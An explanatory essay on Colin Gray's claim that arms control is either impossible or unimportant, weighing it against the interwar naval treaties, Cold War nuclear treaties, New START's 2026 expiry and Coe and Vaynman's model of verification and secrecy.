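# Colin Gray's arms control paradox: are agreements reachable only when they are unnecessary?

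## Gray's argument and its logic

Arms control is military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely, less destructive or less costly to prepare for. It includes treaties that cap missiles or warships, and more modest arrangements such as exchanging data about forces or letting the other side's inspectors onto a base. The definition comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. *No Losers*, Perkovich's 2024 paper on the future of nuclear treaties, still opens with their phrase "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies".

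The arms control paradox is the claim that arms control is impossible between hostile states and unimportant between friendly ones. Its best-known proponent is Colin S. Gray (1943–2020), a British-American strategist who advised the Reagan administration on arms control from 1982 to 1987. He also co-founded the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank whose staff still make similar arguments. Yarmolinsky, reviewing Gray's 1990 book *War, Peace, and Victory*, complained that Gray could "barely contain his contempt for arms control efforts". In *House of Cards* (1992), Gray set out a theory to support that contempt and tested the theory against the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s and the nuclear negotiations that began in 1969.

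### The view Gray attacked

In the 1960s and 1970s, many American analysts explained the nuclear arms race as a cycle of action and reaction. When the United States built a weapon, the Soviet Union felt compelled to respond, and each response led to further escalation. If that was right, American restraint would bring Soviet restraint. In the tribute *On Deterrence, Defense and Arm Control*, Payne (2020), a colleague who shared most of Gray's views, describes this theory as one of Gray's earliest targets. The theory came with a larger hope that talking about nuclear weapons would itself reduce the hostility between the two governments.

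The founders of arms control theory had not promised that it would resolve political conflicts. Gray (1982), in *Understanding the Arms Race*, quotes the analyst Barry Blechman, who said the American theory treated talks as "technical exercises" to reduce the risks that weapons add to an existing conflict, and that its advocates "made no pretense of solving political conflicts". Gray therefore had two sets of opponents. Some thought governments could limit arms without settling their political disputes, while others thought that limiting arms would improve political relations. He answered both groups that politics comes first.

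That answer was already old. Writing in 1954 about the League of Nations disarmament talks of 1925 to 1935, the American diplomat George Kennan called armaments "a symptom rather than a cause" and said thoughtful people had pointed this out many years before the talks began. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge 2026), the latest book-length restatement of Gray's position, quotes Kennan at length. Ronald Reagan made the same point in simpler words: "we're armed because we mistrust each other". Gray added the claim that this makes agreements reachable only when they are unnecessary.

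### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. States acquire weapons to serve political aims.
2. When the aims of two states clash, each one's weapons endanger the other, and that danger creates the need for limits.
3. The same clash makes each state refuse any limit that would take away a capability its aims require.
4. When the clash fades, states accept limits easily, but little danger remains for the limits to reduce.

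It follows that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant", a phrase Payne quotes from *House of Cards*. (The book's jacket summary credits it to the columnist George Will.) Gray summed up the argument a year later in *Weapons Don't Make War*, writing that the "political antagonism that generates the objective need" for arms control is "the very reason why arms control must fail".

Gray's argument depends mainly on the premise that weapons serve political aims. He defended it in *Arms Control Does Not Control Arms* (1993), an article for the Foreign Policy Research Institute. "Lethal instruments are not unimportant," he wrote, "but they acquire their significance from politics." The article opens in 455, when the Eastern Roman emperor Marcian banned the export of weapons to the barbarians. Gray thought modern treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles were about as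 inconvenient as that ban no doubt was for the Huns, because they restrict supply but leave the motive for acquiring weapons unchanged.

Gray's own earlier work poses a problem for this argument. In the 1982 paper he traced the superpower rivalry to an antagonism that was part geopolitical and part ideological, but he also held that inertia and bureaucratic politics drove Soviet weapons programs "very substantially". If so, some of the arsenal served no purpose the leadership cared about, and two enemies could have traded such weapons away without either giving up anything it wanted. Gray could reply that removing weapons nobody would miss is unimportant. But their removal still seems to matter, because surplus weapons cost money and can be involved in accidents, and Schelling and Halperin counted lower costs and a lower risk of war among the purposes of arms control.

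The wording of the paradox also matters. "Either impossible or unimportant" rules out any agreement that is both possible and important. Gray was also fond of a milder version, which *Roundtable 13-9* (Wirtz, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022) gives as "arms control works best when least needed". Similarly, according to the jacket of *House of Cards*, the more motivated nations are to fight, the less interest they will take in significant limits. Richard Perle, who opposed most arms treaties as a Reagan defense official, said in 1999 that agreements were "least obtainable" when they were most useful. Bauer, who attributes the paradox to "hard realists", gives the absolute form, in which arms control is impossible when needed and unnecessary when possible. The absolute form does not follow from the milder one. If willingness to accept limits falls steadily as hostility rises, there is a middle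 range where two states are hostile enough to need an agreement but not too hostile to reach one.

### Three claims that travel together

People who invoke the paradox usually assert that hostile states cannot agree, that agreements between friendly states achieve nothing, and that negotiation cannot improve relations. Any one of these claims could be true while the others were false, and each requires different evidence.

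Taken literally, the claim that hostile states cannot agree is wrong, since the United States and the Soviet Union signed several arms treaties. Defenders therefore qualify it. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, writes that agreements with adversaries are either impossible to conclude or "unlikely to benefit U.S. national security interests". This differs from Gray's charge that such treaties are unimportant, because a treaty that hurts one side has an effect. Dodge goes further and argues that treaties hold back law-abiding democracies while authoritarian governments cheat. If she is right, at least one party to a hostile relationship accepted a limit that bound it, which Gray's third premise rules out. She explains this by saying that Washington misjudged its rivals and its own interest, and it may have. But this explanation relies on one government's mistakes rather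 than the logic of hostility, and governments can correct mistakes. Dodge herself proposes that a "red team" of in-house critics advise every American negotiation.

Trachtenberg gives a persuasive example of the claim that friendly states gain nothing from arms control: the United States neither wants nor needs agreements with Britain or France. But friendship between great powers may not last, as Gray insisted more than most. Payne recalls that Gray predicted in 1999 that Russia would return as a military challenge and immediately threaten Ukraine and the Baltic states. On that cyclical view of history, an agreement made in a warm period could offer protection later, since it would already be in place when relations cooled. Dodge thinks it would not, and points to Russia's failure to keep the agreements of the late 1980s and early 1990s once relations soured.

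The paradox depends most on the claim that negotiation cannot improve relations, though this claim gets the least attention. Without it, Gray's argument would apply only to a single moment. Two governments too hostile to agree this year might keep talking, grow slightly less hostile, and sign an agreement in five years while they were still dangerous to each other. To rule this out, Gray had to hold that arms talks have, in the words of the book's jacket, "merely reflected the temperature of international relations".

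Commentators sympathetic to Gray do not quite say that political relations entirely determine whether arms control succeeds. Payne cites Harold Brown, Jimmy Carter's defense secretary, who judged that the political relationship drove the success of arms control "much more than the other way around", which still allows arms control some influence on politics. Wirtz, introducing the 2022 roundtable, writes that even critics had to admit that the talks reduced suspicion and gave each side a better idea of what worried the other. Perkovich holds that political relations and arms control affect each other, and he thinks an offer to negotiate is useful even if it fails, because other states can learn something about a state's intentions from its refusal. Trachtenberg would have governments keep talking but stop negotiating. He thinks more talk between governments with opposed goals will probably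 uncover more disagreement.

Dodge's evidence on this point is awkward for her own side. She denies that the arms control process ever had any power to improve relations with Moscow, but she also quotes Winston Churchill's 1932 complaint that disarmament talks had "intensified the suspicions and the anxieties of the nations". If talks can make relations worse, they do more than reflect them, and it is fair to ask whether talks on different subjects or with different people might improve them.

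### Can enemies want the same thing?

Schelling and Halperin had an answer to Gray three decades before he published *House of Cards*. Their answer applies to his third premise, which comes close to assuming that whatever one enemy gains the other must lose. In a later preface to *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling recalled a visit from a former British defense minister who admired the book and had been impressed by its basic idea, that conflict and common interest can belong to one structure. The minister had known that enemies could have some interests in common, but he had thought those interests were separate from the conflict.

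The nuclear standoff is the standard example. Suppose two states each have missiles that a surprise attack could destroy. In a crisis, each is tempted to fire first, partly because it fears that the other is tempted too. A limit that leaves both able to retaliate after any attack removes the advantage of going first and makes both safer, even if they remain just as hostile. Gallagher, in the same roundtable, traces this reasoning to Schelling, Halperin and the Australian scholar Hedley Bull. They added that reliable communications and command systems would serve both sides too, because neither wants a war that starts from a misunderstanding. In a 1960 essay, reprinted in 2005, Schelling called the whole field "military collaboration with potential enemies". In such cases hostility makes concessions harder to accept, but it also makes the shared danger more frightening.

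Gray knew this argument well and thought it failed on the facts. By 1982 he had concluded that the previous decade's talks had failed because of "far too narrow a base of common interests". American negotiators had assumed, for example, that both governments wanted to reduce the burden of defense spending and reach a plateau in weaponry. He wrote that these assumptions were true of the United States but no guide to the Soviet Union, whose planners wanted forces that could destroy the enemy's weapons and help the country survive a nuclear war. Both sides could prefer peace to war and still disagree completely about which weapons made war more likely. Soviet leaders expected to lose something useful under a limit that American leaders thought would make both countries safer.

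This is a serious reply, but it concerns one rivalry and depends on how much common interest the two sides shared. In 1982 Gray was still asking whether there was "a sufficient basis of common interest" for talks to produce something minimally useful. Ten years later he had a general answer that covered every pair of enemies, which evidence about Soviet planners cannot support.

The political scientist Robert Jervis observed in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that if arms control is meant to make war less likely, any theory of it must rest on a theory of why wars happen. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, a 2018 article, explains what two such theories imply. If certain weapons cause wars by rewarding whoever shoots first, limiting those weapons can prevent a war even while the political quarrel continues. If aggressive governments cause wars, limits help only when they leave the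 peaceful side stronger, and an aggressive government has every reason to refuse such limits. Gray's conclusion fits the second theory but fits poorly with the first, and scholars have not settled which theory is right.

The same article suggests that rivals can reach agreement with very little common interest. It argues that successful treaties have historically served several purposes at once, with some supporters expecting benefits soon and others later. Two rivals can therefore sign the same treaty because each expects to gain an advantage. One of them will probably be disappointed, but the limit exists in the meantime.

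### The danger of arguing in a circle

When two rivals sign a treaty and keep it, someone who believes in the paradox can always say that their relations must already have improved. Dodge argues, for example, that the change in relations under Mikhail Gorbachev made possible the 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. She may well be right about the history, but the reasoning is circular if the treaty is also the proof that relations had changed. "Hostile" would then mean little more than "unwilling to sign", and the statement that hostile states do not sign would be true by definition.

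A second way to defend Gray's paradox against counterexamples is to call an agreement unimportant if the governments that signed it were still plainly enemies. Dodge does this with the superpower agreements of the 1970s, which in her judgment "accomplished precisely nothing" of the limitation Americans had expected. She may also be right about that. But if defenders take any treaty that works as proof that the parties were no longer hostile, and dismiss any treaty between hostile parties as unimportant, then no treaty could count against Gray.

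The solution is to define both terms in advance. Hostility has to mean how far two states' political aims conflict, and the evidence for it has to be independent of whether they sign agreements, such as territorial claims, threats against the other's allies, or support for the other's enemies. Importance also needs an independent test, for instance whether a state gave up a weapon that it had the money and the plans to build. Signing a treaty is poor evidence of friendship in any case. *The Purposes of Arms Control* warns that states often use negotiations as "vehicles for advancing their own competitive agendas", so a treaty may be part of the rivalry. That warning should trouble Gray's followers, but it should trouble arms control enthusiasts at least as much, since they tend to treat each new agreement as a sign that relations are improving.

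### An invented example

The numerical example below shows where Gray and his critics disagree. The numbers are made up for illustration, and neither side uses them.

Let *h* stand for hostility, from 0 (none) to 1 (total). Suppose the need for an agreement equals *h* and the chance of reaching one equals 1 − *h*, so that bitter enemies need an agreement most and are least likely to get it. The expected benefit is the need multiplied by the chance, or *h*(1 − *h*). The last column of the table keeps the same need but assumes that willingness to agree drops much faster as hostility rises, so the chance is (1 − *h*)⁴.

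| Hostility *h* | Benefit if chance is 1 − *h* | Benefit if chance is (1 − *h*)⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |

In both versions, as Gray argued, the chance of an agreement falls as the need for it rises. In the middle column, arms control is still useful. It does the most good between moderate rivals, at *h* = 0.5, and little for close friends or mortal enemies. In the right-hand column, the peak falls to about 0.08 and moves down to *h* = 0.2, where the parties are nearly friends. This is much closer to the world Gray described. Arms control becomes "either impossible or unimportant" only if willingness collapses almost as soon as any hostility appears. With an exponent of 19 instead of 4, the best available agreement has a value of about 0.02.

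Schelling's point about shared danger would change the shape of the curve. If fear of war offset the reluctance to make concessions, so that the chance of agreement stayed at 0.3 however hostile the parties were, the benefit would be 0.3*h*, and the worst enemies would gain the most from trying.

So much of the disagreement is about how quickly willingness to agree falls as hostility rises, which logic cannot determine. The arithmetic also assumes that agreements never do harm, which Dodge would dispute, and that only hostility lowers the chance of a deal. Bitter rivals might instead fail to agree because neither can check whether the other is cheating.

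## What past treaties show

According to Payne's foreword to Dodge's study, Gray liked to ask, "As peace breaks out, can arms control be far behind?" If the joke is right, treaties that matter should appear only after a political thaw. Egel and Vaynman (2021) argue in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that each half of the paradox is overstated and that combining them makes people too pessimistic, since governments have signed agreements both when relations were good and when they were bad.

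### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

In 1921 Britain, Japan and the United States were rivals rather than enemies. They had recently fought on the same side in the First World War, but each was planning a large new battle fleet. The United States and Japan distrusted each other over China and the Pacific, while Britain was still allied with Japan.

The Washington treaty of 1922 capped total battleship tonnage at 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The signatories also agreed to build almost no new battleships for ten years. The treaty was important because the United States gave up most of the big warships it had under construction, although Congress was already becoming less willing to pay for them.

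The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers or submarines, and the competition shifted to them. The London treaty of 1930 set limits on both. It allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12, and gave each the same tonnage of submarines, but France and Italy did not accept these limits. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the system, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936.

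Eric Edelman, a former American under secretary of defense, draws a lesson close to Gray's in *Arms Control* (2021), a brief for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a think tank. He credits the treaties with slowing a naval race in the 1920s, before German and Japanese rearmament overwhelmed them, and concludes that politics decides whether arms control succeeds. But he also stresses that the diplomats in Washington negotiated an agreement on China, the main object of rivalry in East Asia, alongside the naval treaty. The political settlement and the arms limits were part of the same bargain, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that states must end their quarrel before they can limit their weapons.

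Dodge is harsher and thinks the interwar agreements absorbed the energy of democratic diplomats and gave their governments an excuse to disarm. Edelman's account partly supports her, since it shows that the United States never built the fleet the treaty allowed and that its promise not to fortify Pacific bases caused its navy severe problems. Still, the limits held for about fourteen years among moderate rivals and broke down when Japan's aims changed, which fits the milder version of Gray's claim better than the absolute one.

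### The test ban of 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962. Ten months later, they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Relations had improved slightly in between, enough for the two governments to agree on a hotline, but the Berlin Wall still divided the city two years after it was built, and neither government had given up any of its aims.

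The negotiators had hoped to ban all tests. Underground tests were the obstacle, because seismologists could not always tell them from earthquakes, and someone would have to visit the site to settle a doubtful case. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, while the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political rather than technical judgments about how much doubt a government could accept. Each visit would also have been an opportunity for spying. The two sides disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language too, so agreeing on five inspections might not have been enough to secure a full ban.

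Opponents of a complete test ban also argued that a country could hide a test by exploding the bomb in a large enough underground cavity, which weakens the seismic signal. The effect was real, but how easily a cheat could exploit it depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, and opponents could pick the assumptions that made cheating look easiest. The negotiators eventually left underground tests out of the treaty, which removed the need for inspectors.

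Both countries then moved their tests underground, where the Soviet Union continued until 1990 and the United States until 1992. In Gray's terms, they had given up something neither needed. The clearest gain was less radioactive fallout, which is valuable but is not among the purposes Schelling and Halperin listed. Dodge's complaint about testing concerns the later treaty banning all nuclear tests. She writes that the United States has kept to it without ratifying it, while Russia and China have reportedly carried out small nuclear explosions.

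The episode fits Gray's conclusion better than it fits his explanation. The inspection problem arose from hostility, since friends would worry less about spies, but a better seismograph would have eased it without any change in Soviet aims. The limited treaty also proved durable. In *Arms Control's Enduring Worth*, published two years before *House of Cards*, Bunn (1990) points out that the superpowers made a series of reciprocal gestures of restraint in 1963 and 1964. Only the one they had put in a ratified treaty was still in force when he wrote.

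### SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) grew out of a secret letter that President Lyndon Johnson sent to the Soviet premier in January 1967. Perkovich quotes Johnson's warning that an unlimited race in missiles and missile defenses would bring "colossal costs" without making either people much safer. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 delayed the talks. By the time Richard Nixon signed the agreements in Moscow in May 1972, the two governments were in the period of eased tension known as détente, though two weeks before the summit Nixon had ordered the mining of the North Vietnamese harbor that Soviet supply ships used.

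The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let the United States and the Soviet Union each defend two sites, with 100 interceptors per site, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. A separate five-year agreement froze land-based missile launchers at roughly 1,050 for the United States and 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and set further ceilings for submarines. It did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry.

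The Soviet buildup that followed is the best evidence Gray's defenders have. By Dodge's figures, Soviet strategic warheads rose from about 2,500 in 1972 to more than 10,000 in the late 1980s. She also cites a Soviet general, Nikolai Detinov, who recalled the American push for the ABM Treaty as a "pleasant surprise" because the treaty freed money for offensive missiles. Trachtenberg calls the treaty the "poster child" for a Soviet strategy of using talks to hold back American technology.

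The United States began putting several warheads on each missile in 1970, and its own strategic warheads roughly doubled over the decade. Both countries used the same loophole. This makes it harder to contrast American restraint with Soviet greed, but it strengthens the charge that the freeze on launchers achieved little. Perkovich, who favors arms control, notes that Senator Stuart Symington, generally known as a hawk, complained in 1972 that the administration was using the talks to "sandbag the Congress" into heavy spending on new weapons.

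The ABM Treaty is harder to dismiss as unimportant. The Pentagon had planned up to twelve missile defense sites and completed one. Bunn notes that Reagan could drop the unratified SALT II agreement with moderate political damage, but found it impossible to undo the ABM Treaty. Gray's defenders complain that the treaty held back American defenses for thirty years, which implies that it was an important agreement between rivals, even if they think it was a bad one.

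### The INF Treaty, 1987

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 working missiles, many of them new, with inspectors from both sides watching. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846.

Egel and Vaynman call this treaty a "key example" of one that governments negotiated amid tense relations. Dodge credits the political change under Gorbachev. Edelman agrees with her, arguing that the quarrel over who controlled Europe had largely receded because of change inside the Soviet Union.

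Apart from the treaty itself, the political facts of December 1987 do not fully support either description. The two states were still rivals with clashing aims, but Soviet leaders had begun to change their minds. Soviet troops were fighting in Afghanistan against rebels whom the United States was arming. The Soviet army still held Eastern Europe, and the Berlin Wall stood for almost two more years. So Edelman's account suits the strategic treaty of 1991 better than the 1987 treaty. But Gorbachev and Reagan had already held two summits, and Egel and Vaynman themselves say that Soviet leaders had become less anxious about secrecy, which made inspections easier to accept.

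Part of the disagreement is about dates. Reagan proposed eliminating these missiles in November 1981, and Soviet negotiators walked out two years later, during one of the worst periods of the Cold War. Gorbachev accepted the idea in 1987. Dodge can therefore correctly say that hostility blocked the deal until Moscow changed, and her critics can correctly say that the talks began when relations were terrible.

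They lead to different advice, though. Egel and Vaynman argue that negotiations often outlast leaders and periods of tension, so a government that refuses to start when tensions are high may have nothing ready when they ease. Trachtenberg's advice to talk with adversaries without negotiating would have left Reagan with no proposal for Gorbachev to accept. Dodge could reply that American pressure mattered more than the proposal. She credits Reagan's policies with persuading Soviet leaders that they needed political reform, and writes that his 1986 decision to abandon the SALT limits "apparently facilitated" the later treaties.

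A third reading, from Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, is that doubts on both sides probably helped produce the treaty, because neither government could any longer be sure that the other would cheat. In September 1987 Reagan's advisers met with him in a Miami hotel room and argued about whether the new Soviet leaders intended to cooperate. Officials in Moscow had meanwhile written memos weighing Reagan's falling popularity and his party's losses in the 1986 elections.

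The treaty's end is as open to dispute as its beginning. Russia developed a missile the treaty banned, and the United States publicly accused it of a violation in 2014 and withdrew in 2019. Hostility explains some of this. But Edelman also describes Russian officials complaining from 2005 onward that China, Pakistan and Iran were free to build missiles that Russia could not have. In 2007 the Russian defense minister told his American counterpart that he wanted to place such missiles in the south and east, facing those countries. Gray's paradox concerns two rivals, so it explains little about a treaty that fails partly because of other countries.

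### From START to New START

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) and its successors limited the long-range weapons that the two countries aim at each other.

| Treaty | Signed | Limit on strategic warheads, each side | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 1991 | 6,000 | Expired 2009 |
| START II | 1993 | 3,000–3,500 | Never took effect |
| Moscow Treaty | 2002 | 1,700–2,200 | Replaced 2011 |
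| New START | 2010 | 1,550 | Expired February 2026 |

These figures make the early treaties look more effective than they were, because each treaty used its own counting rules. While START I was under negotiation, Bunn calculated that it would cut overall forces by 10 to 20 percent rather than the advertised 50 percent, though it would halve the number of warheads on Soviet missiles. New START counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it carried. Even so, total stockpiles fell from peaks of about 31,000 American and 40,000 Soviet warheads to roughly 4,000 on each side in 2024, according to Perkovich.

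This period fits Gray's argument best, because hostility collapsed and treaties followed quickly. Dodge argues that Russia, with its economy in ruins, would probably have had to cut its forces in the 1990s anyway. If so, the treaties recorded reductions that would have happened without them.

Bunn had already answered this argument in 1990. Both sides were then cutting forces on their own, but he wanted the cuts written into treaties because a later government would find it slow and expensive to rebuild what it had destroyed. An episode that Dodge counts as a failure of arms control gives Bunn some support. In 1991 and 1992 Washington and Moscow promised each other to reduce their short-range nuclear weapons, without a treaty or inspections. Dodge reports that the United States cut its nuclear weapons in Europe by 97 percent from their peak, while Russia kept almost every type it had. Yet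 in the same decade Russia carried out the inspected cuts in long-range weapons that START I required. The comparison is imperfect because Russia, with its army weakened, had more use for short-range weapons, but it suggests that a binding, inspected agreement can secure cuts that good relations alone may not.

New START came after Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia and stayed in force after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Dodge objects that it made only the United States reduce and that Russia had more deployed warheads in 2022 than in 2011. She is right, but the Russian increase was small, from 1,537 to 1,549, while American warheads fell from 1,800 to 1,420. The treaty required little of Russia at the start, but it seems to have kept Russian warheads under a ceiling through eleven years of worsening relations. Russia then refused inspections and, in February 2023, suspended its participation.

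By early December 2026 no treaty had replaced New START. When it expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. As those months ended, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'best' became the enemy of the good", 2026) reported that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and the two governments were holding no talks. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). In November the American, Chinese and Russian leaders met in Shenzhen and agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, according to *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security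 Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

Hostility is part of the reason for the gap. But Russia offered to keep the limits, and Washington declined, partly because of China. Dodge thinks Washington was right to decline, arguing that Russia would have ignored any limits it found inconvenient.

### The record of violations

That suspicion runs through both recent restatements of Gray, Trachtenberg's 2025 article and Dodge's 2026 study. Both come from the institute that Gray co-founded, and both look mainly for violations in the record. Much of that record is undisputed. The Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that the ABM Treaty forbade. American intelligence found it in 1983, but Moscow didn't admit the violation until 1989. Russia also broke the INF Treaty and, according to Trachtenberg, the Open Skies Treaty, which let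 countries fly unarmed observation planes over one another.

Dodge's most telling example is the battleship *Bismarck*, which displaced 41,700 tons although Germany had announced 35,000. British naval officials resisted the evidence until after they had sunk the ship. Dodge's summary wrongly counts Germany among the states bound by the Washington treaty. Germany's obligations came from the Versailles peace treaty and a 1935 agreement with Britain. In the first years after Versailles, Allied inspectors could go almost anywhere in Germany at any time. They found violations, but their governments did little about them. Better verification would not have helped, because the governments lacked the will to act. This strongly supports Gray's view that politics comes first.

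Cheating does not necessarily make a treaty worthless. Egel and Vaynman note that Washington negotiated both the INF Treaty and START I while Soviet violations of earlier agreements were still unresolved. The Krasnoyarsk radar was a serious breach, but the Soviet Union never built the nationwide missile defense that the ABM Treaty was meant to prevent. Open Skies observation flights gave the United States useful information about Russian activity in Ukraine in 2014, despite Russia's violations. Perkovich also criticizes American conduct, writing that Russia tends to cheat on agreements and the United States tends to walk out of them. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and, under Donald Trump, the nuclear deal with Iran, both times while the other party was complying.

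### Does restraint improve relations?

Some historical evidence supports Perkovich's view that restraint and better relations reinforce each other. Edelman cites the historian Hal Brands, who argues that quiet progress on arms control under Johnson contributed to the détente of the 1970s. If Brands is right, the thaw that supposedly made SALT possible resulted partly from earlier arms control.

The later record is discouraging. Within eight years of SALT I, the Soviet Union had intervened in Angola and Ethiopia and invaded Afghanistan. In 2010 the American diplomat Steven Pifer told the Senate that New START had been "a major driver" of better relations with Russia. Dodge quotes him pointedly, since Russia seized Crimea four years later. Egel and Vaynman suggest, more modestly, that an agreement from a warm period can still help once relations sour. Their example is the Vienna Document, a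 set of European rules on exchanging military information, which was still working when they wrote in March 2021. Eleven months later Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. At most, then, restraint seems to help governments that already want better relations, and it has not held back one that had decided on war.

### What the cases cannot settle

Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, but writers in this debate keep choosing from fewer than ten, nearly all of them involving the United States. Dodge and her critics each have reason to emphasize the cases that support their argument, the *Bismarck* for her and the 1987 INF Treaty for them. Writers rarely say much about attempts that never produced a treaty, although these might be the best evidence for Gray.

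Hindsight also affects how hostile a period seems. Historians call 1972 détente because they know about the summit and the treaties, and they see 1987 as the end of the Cold War because they know what happened in 1989. Reagan's advisers in the Miami hotel room did not know that the Soviet Union would let Eastern Europe go, or that it would soon collapse.

The hardest problem is that nobody can observe how an arms race would have gone without a treaty. Dodge cites General William Odom's judgment that the ABM Treaty led the Soviet Union to build more offensive weapons than it otherwise would have. Johnson had feared the reverse, that missile defenses would drive both sides to build more missiles to overwhelm them. Dodge treats the American withdrawal from the treaty in 2002 as a test, because the Moscow Treaty's deep cuts followed within months. But Russia was then poor and on fairly good terms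 with Washington, which could also explain the cuts. In 2018, when neither condition still held, Vladimir Putin unveiled new nuclear weapons and presented them as his answer to the withdrawal.

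## What models and treaty data show

Enemies may fail to limit their weapons because they want incompatible things, as Gray thought, or because neither can check whether the other is cheating. Historical cases rarely show which explanation is right, since hostile governments also keep secrets from each other. Coe and Vaynman (2019) use a mathematical model to separate the two in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, and conclude that checking is the main obstacle, because inspections thorough enough to prove a state is complying may also show its rival how to defeat it.

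The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, roughly 2.2 percent of global output. An arms race usually leaves one side stronger, and that side then gets more of what it wants. The rivals could instead skip the race, settle on roughly the terms it would have produced, and keep the money. This is as true of bitter enemies as of moderate rivals, so hostility alone does not explain why rivals keep arming.

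### How the model works

In the model, two states have a dispute in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, so they are about as hostile as Gray could ask. State B can try to arm. State A can respond with sanctions, air strikes, an invasion or an arms buildup of its own. (In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that similar results hold when both states can arm.) Each round goes like this:

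1. A offers B a settlement of the dispute for that round, or takes costly action against B.
2. B decides whether to let A monitor it, and then accepts or rejects the offer. If B rejects it, a costly conflict follows.
3. If B accepts, it decides whether to pay for an attempt to arm, which may fail.
4. If the attempt succeeds, A learns of it immediately, because B wants to bargain with its new strength. If it fails, A may still detect it, and is more likely to do so if B has allowed monitoring.

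Without a deal, state B arms, because a stronger B can demand better terms. State A either accepts this or spends resources to stop it. Under a deal, B agrees not to arm, and A offers better terms than B's present strength could force. This saves both B's spending on arms and any spending by A to stop it.

B will keep its promise only if cheating does not pay. With the notation slightly simplified, the condition is:

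δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in one round, and τ is the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states save by keeping the deal. G is how much better off B would be with new weapons than if A caught and punished it, and k is the cost of an attempt. The discount factor δ is below 1 because the next round counts for a little less than this one. The left-hand side is B's expected loss from cheating, since A stops rewarding B if A detects the attempt or the new weapons appear, and the right-hand side is B's expected gain. Better detection raises the left-hand side, so for any expected gain there is a minimum level of monitoring that makes a deal hold.

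Sometimes A can reach that minimum with its own spies and satellites, so the two states can make a "closed deal" without inspectors. Otherwise they need an "open deal", in which B admits inspectors or reports on its forces. If inspectors learned only whether B was arming, an open deal would always be possible, however tempted B was to cheat. If the monitoring is perfect, A finds out as soon as B starts to arm and can respond exactly as it would have without a deal. A therefore loses nothing by signing and does not have to trust B.

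Inspectors checking a base for banned missiles may also learn what other weapons it holds and how to attack it. Inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may therefore also reveal secrets that weaken the inspected state, a problem called the transparency-security trade-off. The inspecting state can promise not to exploit what it learns, but the inspected state has no reason to believe the promise, so it will refuse any openness that would make attacking or outbuilding it more attractive to the other side than keeping the deal. No deal can work if detecting cheating requires more monitoring than the inspected state will accept.

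Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that inspectors must see at least 60 percent of a missile factory to detect cheating, but the owner will show them at most 40 percent. No deal is possible, because an adequate inspection would reveal more than the owner will allow. If a new sensor can detect cheating while exposing only 30 percent of the site, the two sides could agree on any level of access between 30 and 40 percent, even though they are as hostile as before.

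Gray could reply that the 40 percent itself measures hostility, because a state that expected no attack would show its visitors almost everything. This is partly right, since the ceiling in the model depends on how much A could gain in a conflict by using what it learned. But the ceiling also depends on what else is on the site, and the 60 percent depends on the size of the weapon and the quality of the instruments. Governments can change some of these factors without becoming less hostile.

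The model also produces something close to Gray's paradox, but the obstacle is monitoring rather than hostility. The more a secret weapon would shift the balance of power, the more tempting it is to build one, and the closer the monitoring has to be. Coe and Vaynman note that a ban on nuclear weapons would need closer monitoring than a limit of a hundred, because cheating would matter more. The most important limits are therefore often the hardest to verify, though better sensors can reduce this problem in a way they can't reduce hostility.

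Gray would probably have challenged the assumption that both states know the costs of arming and how a conflict would likely turn out. Real rivals often disagree about who would win an arms race, and if each expects to win, no settlement will look better to both than racing. Coe and Vaynman answer a related objection, that some governments believe in nuclear superiority, by pointing out that these governments should still want it as cheaply as possible, but this reply does not address the case where both governments want superiority.

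### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the model on Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the superpowers during the Cold War. By their calculation, these arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. Only some unknown part of that spending is due to the trade-off.

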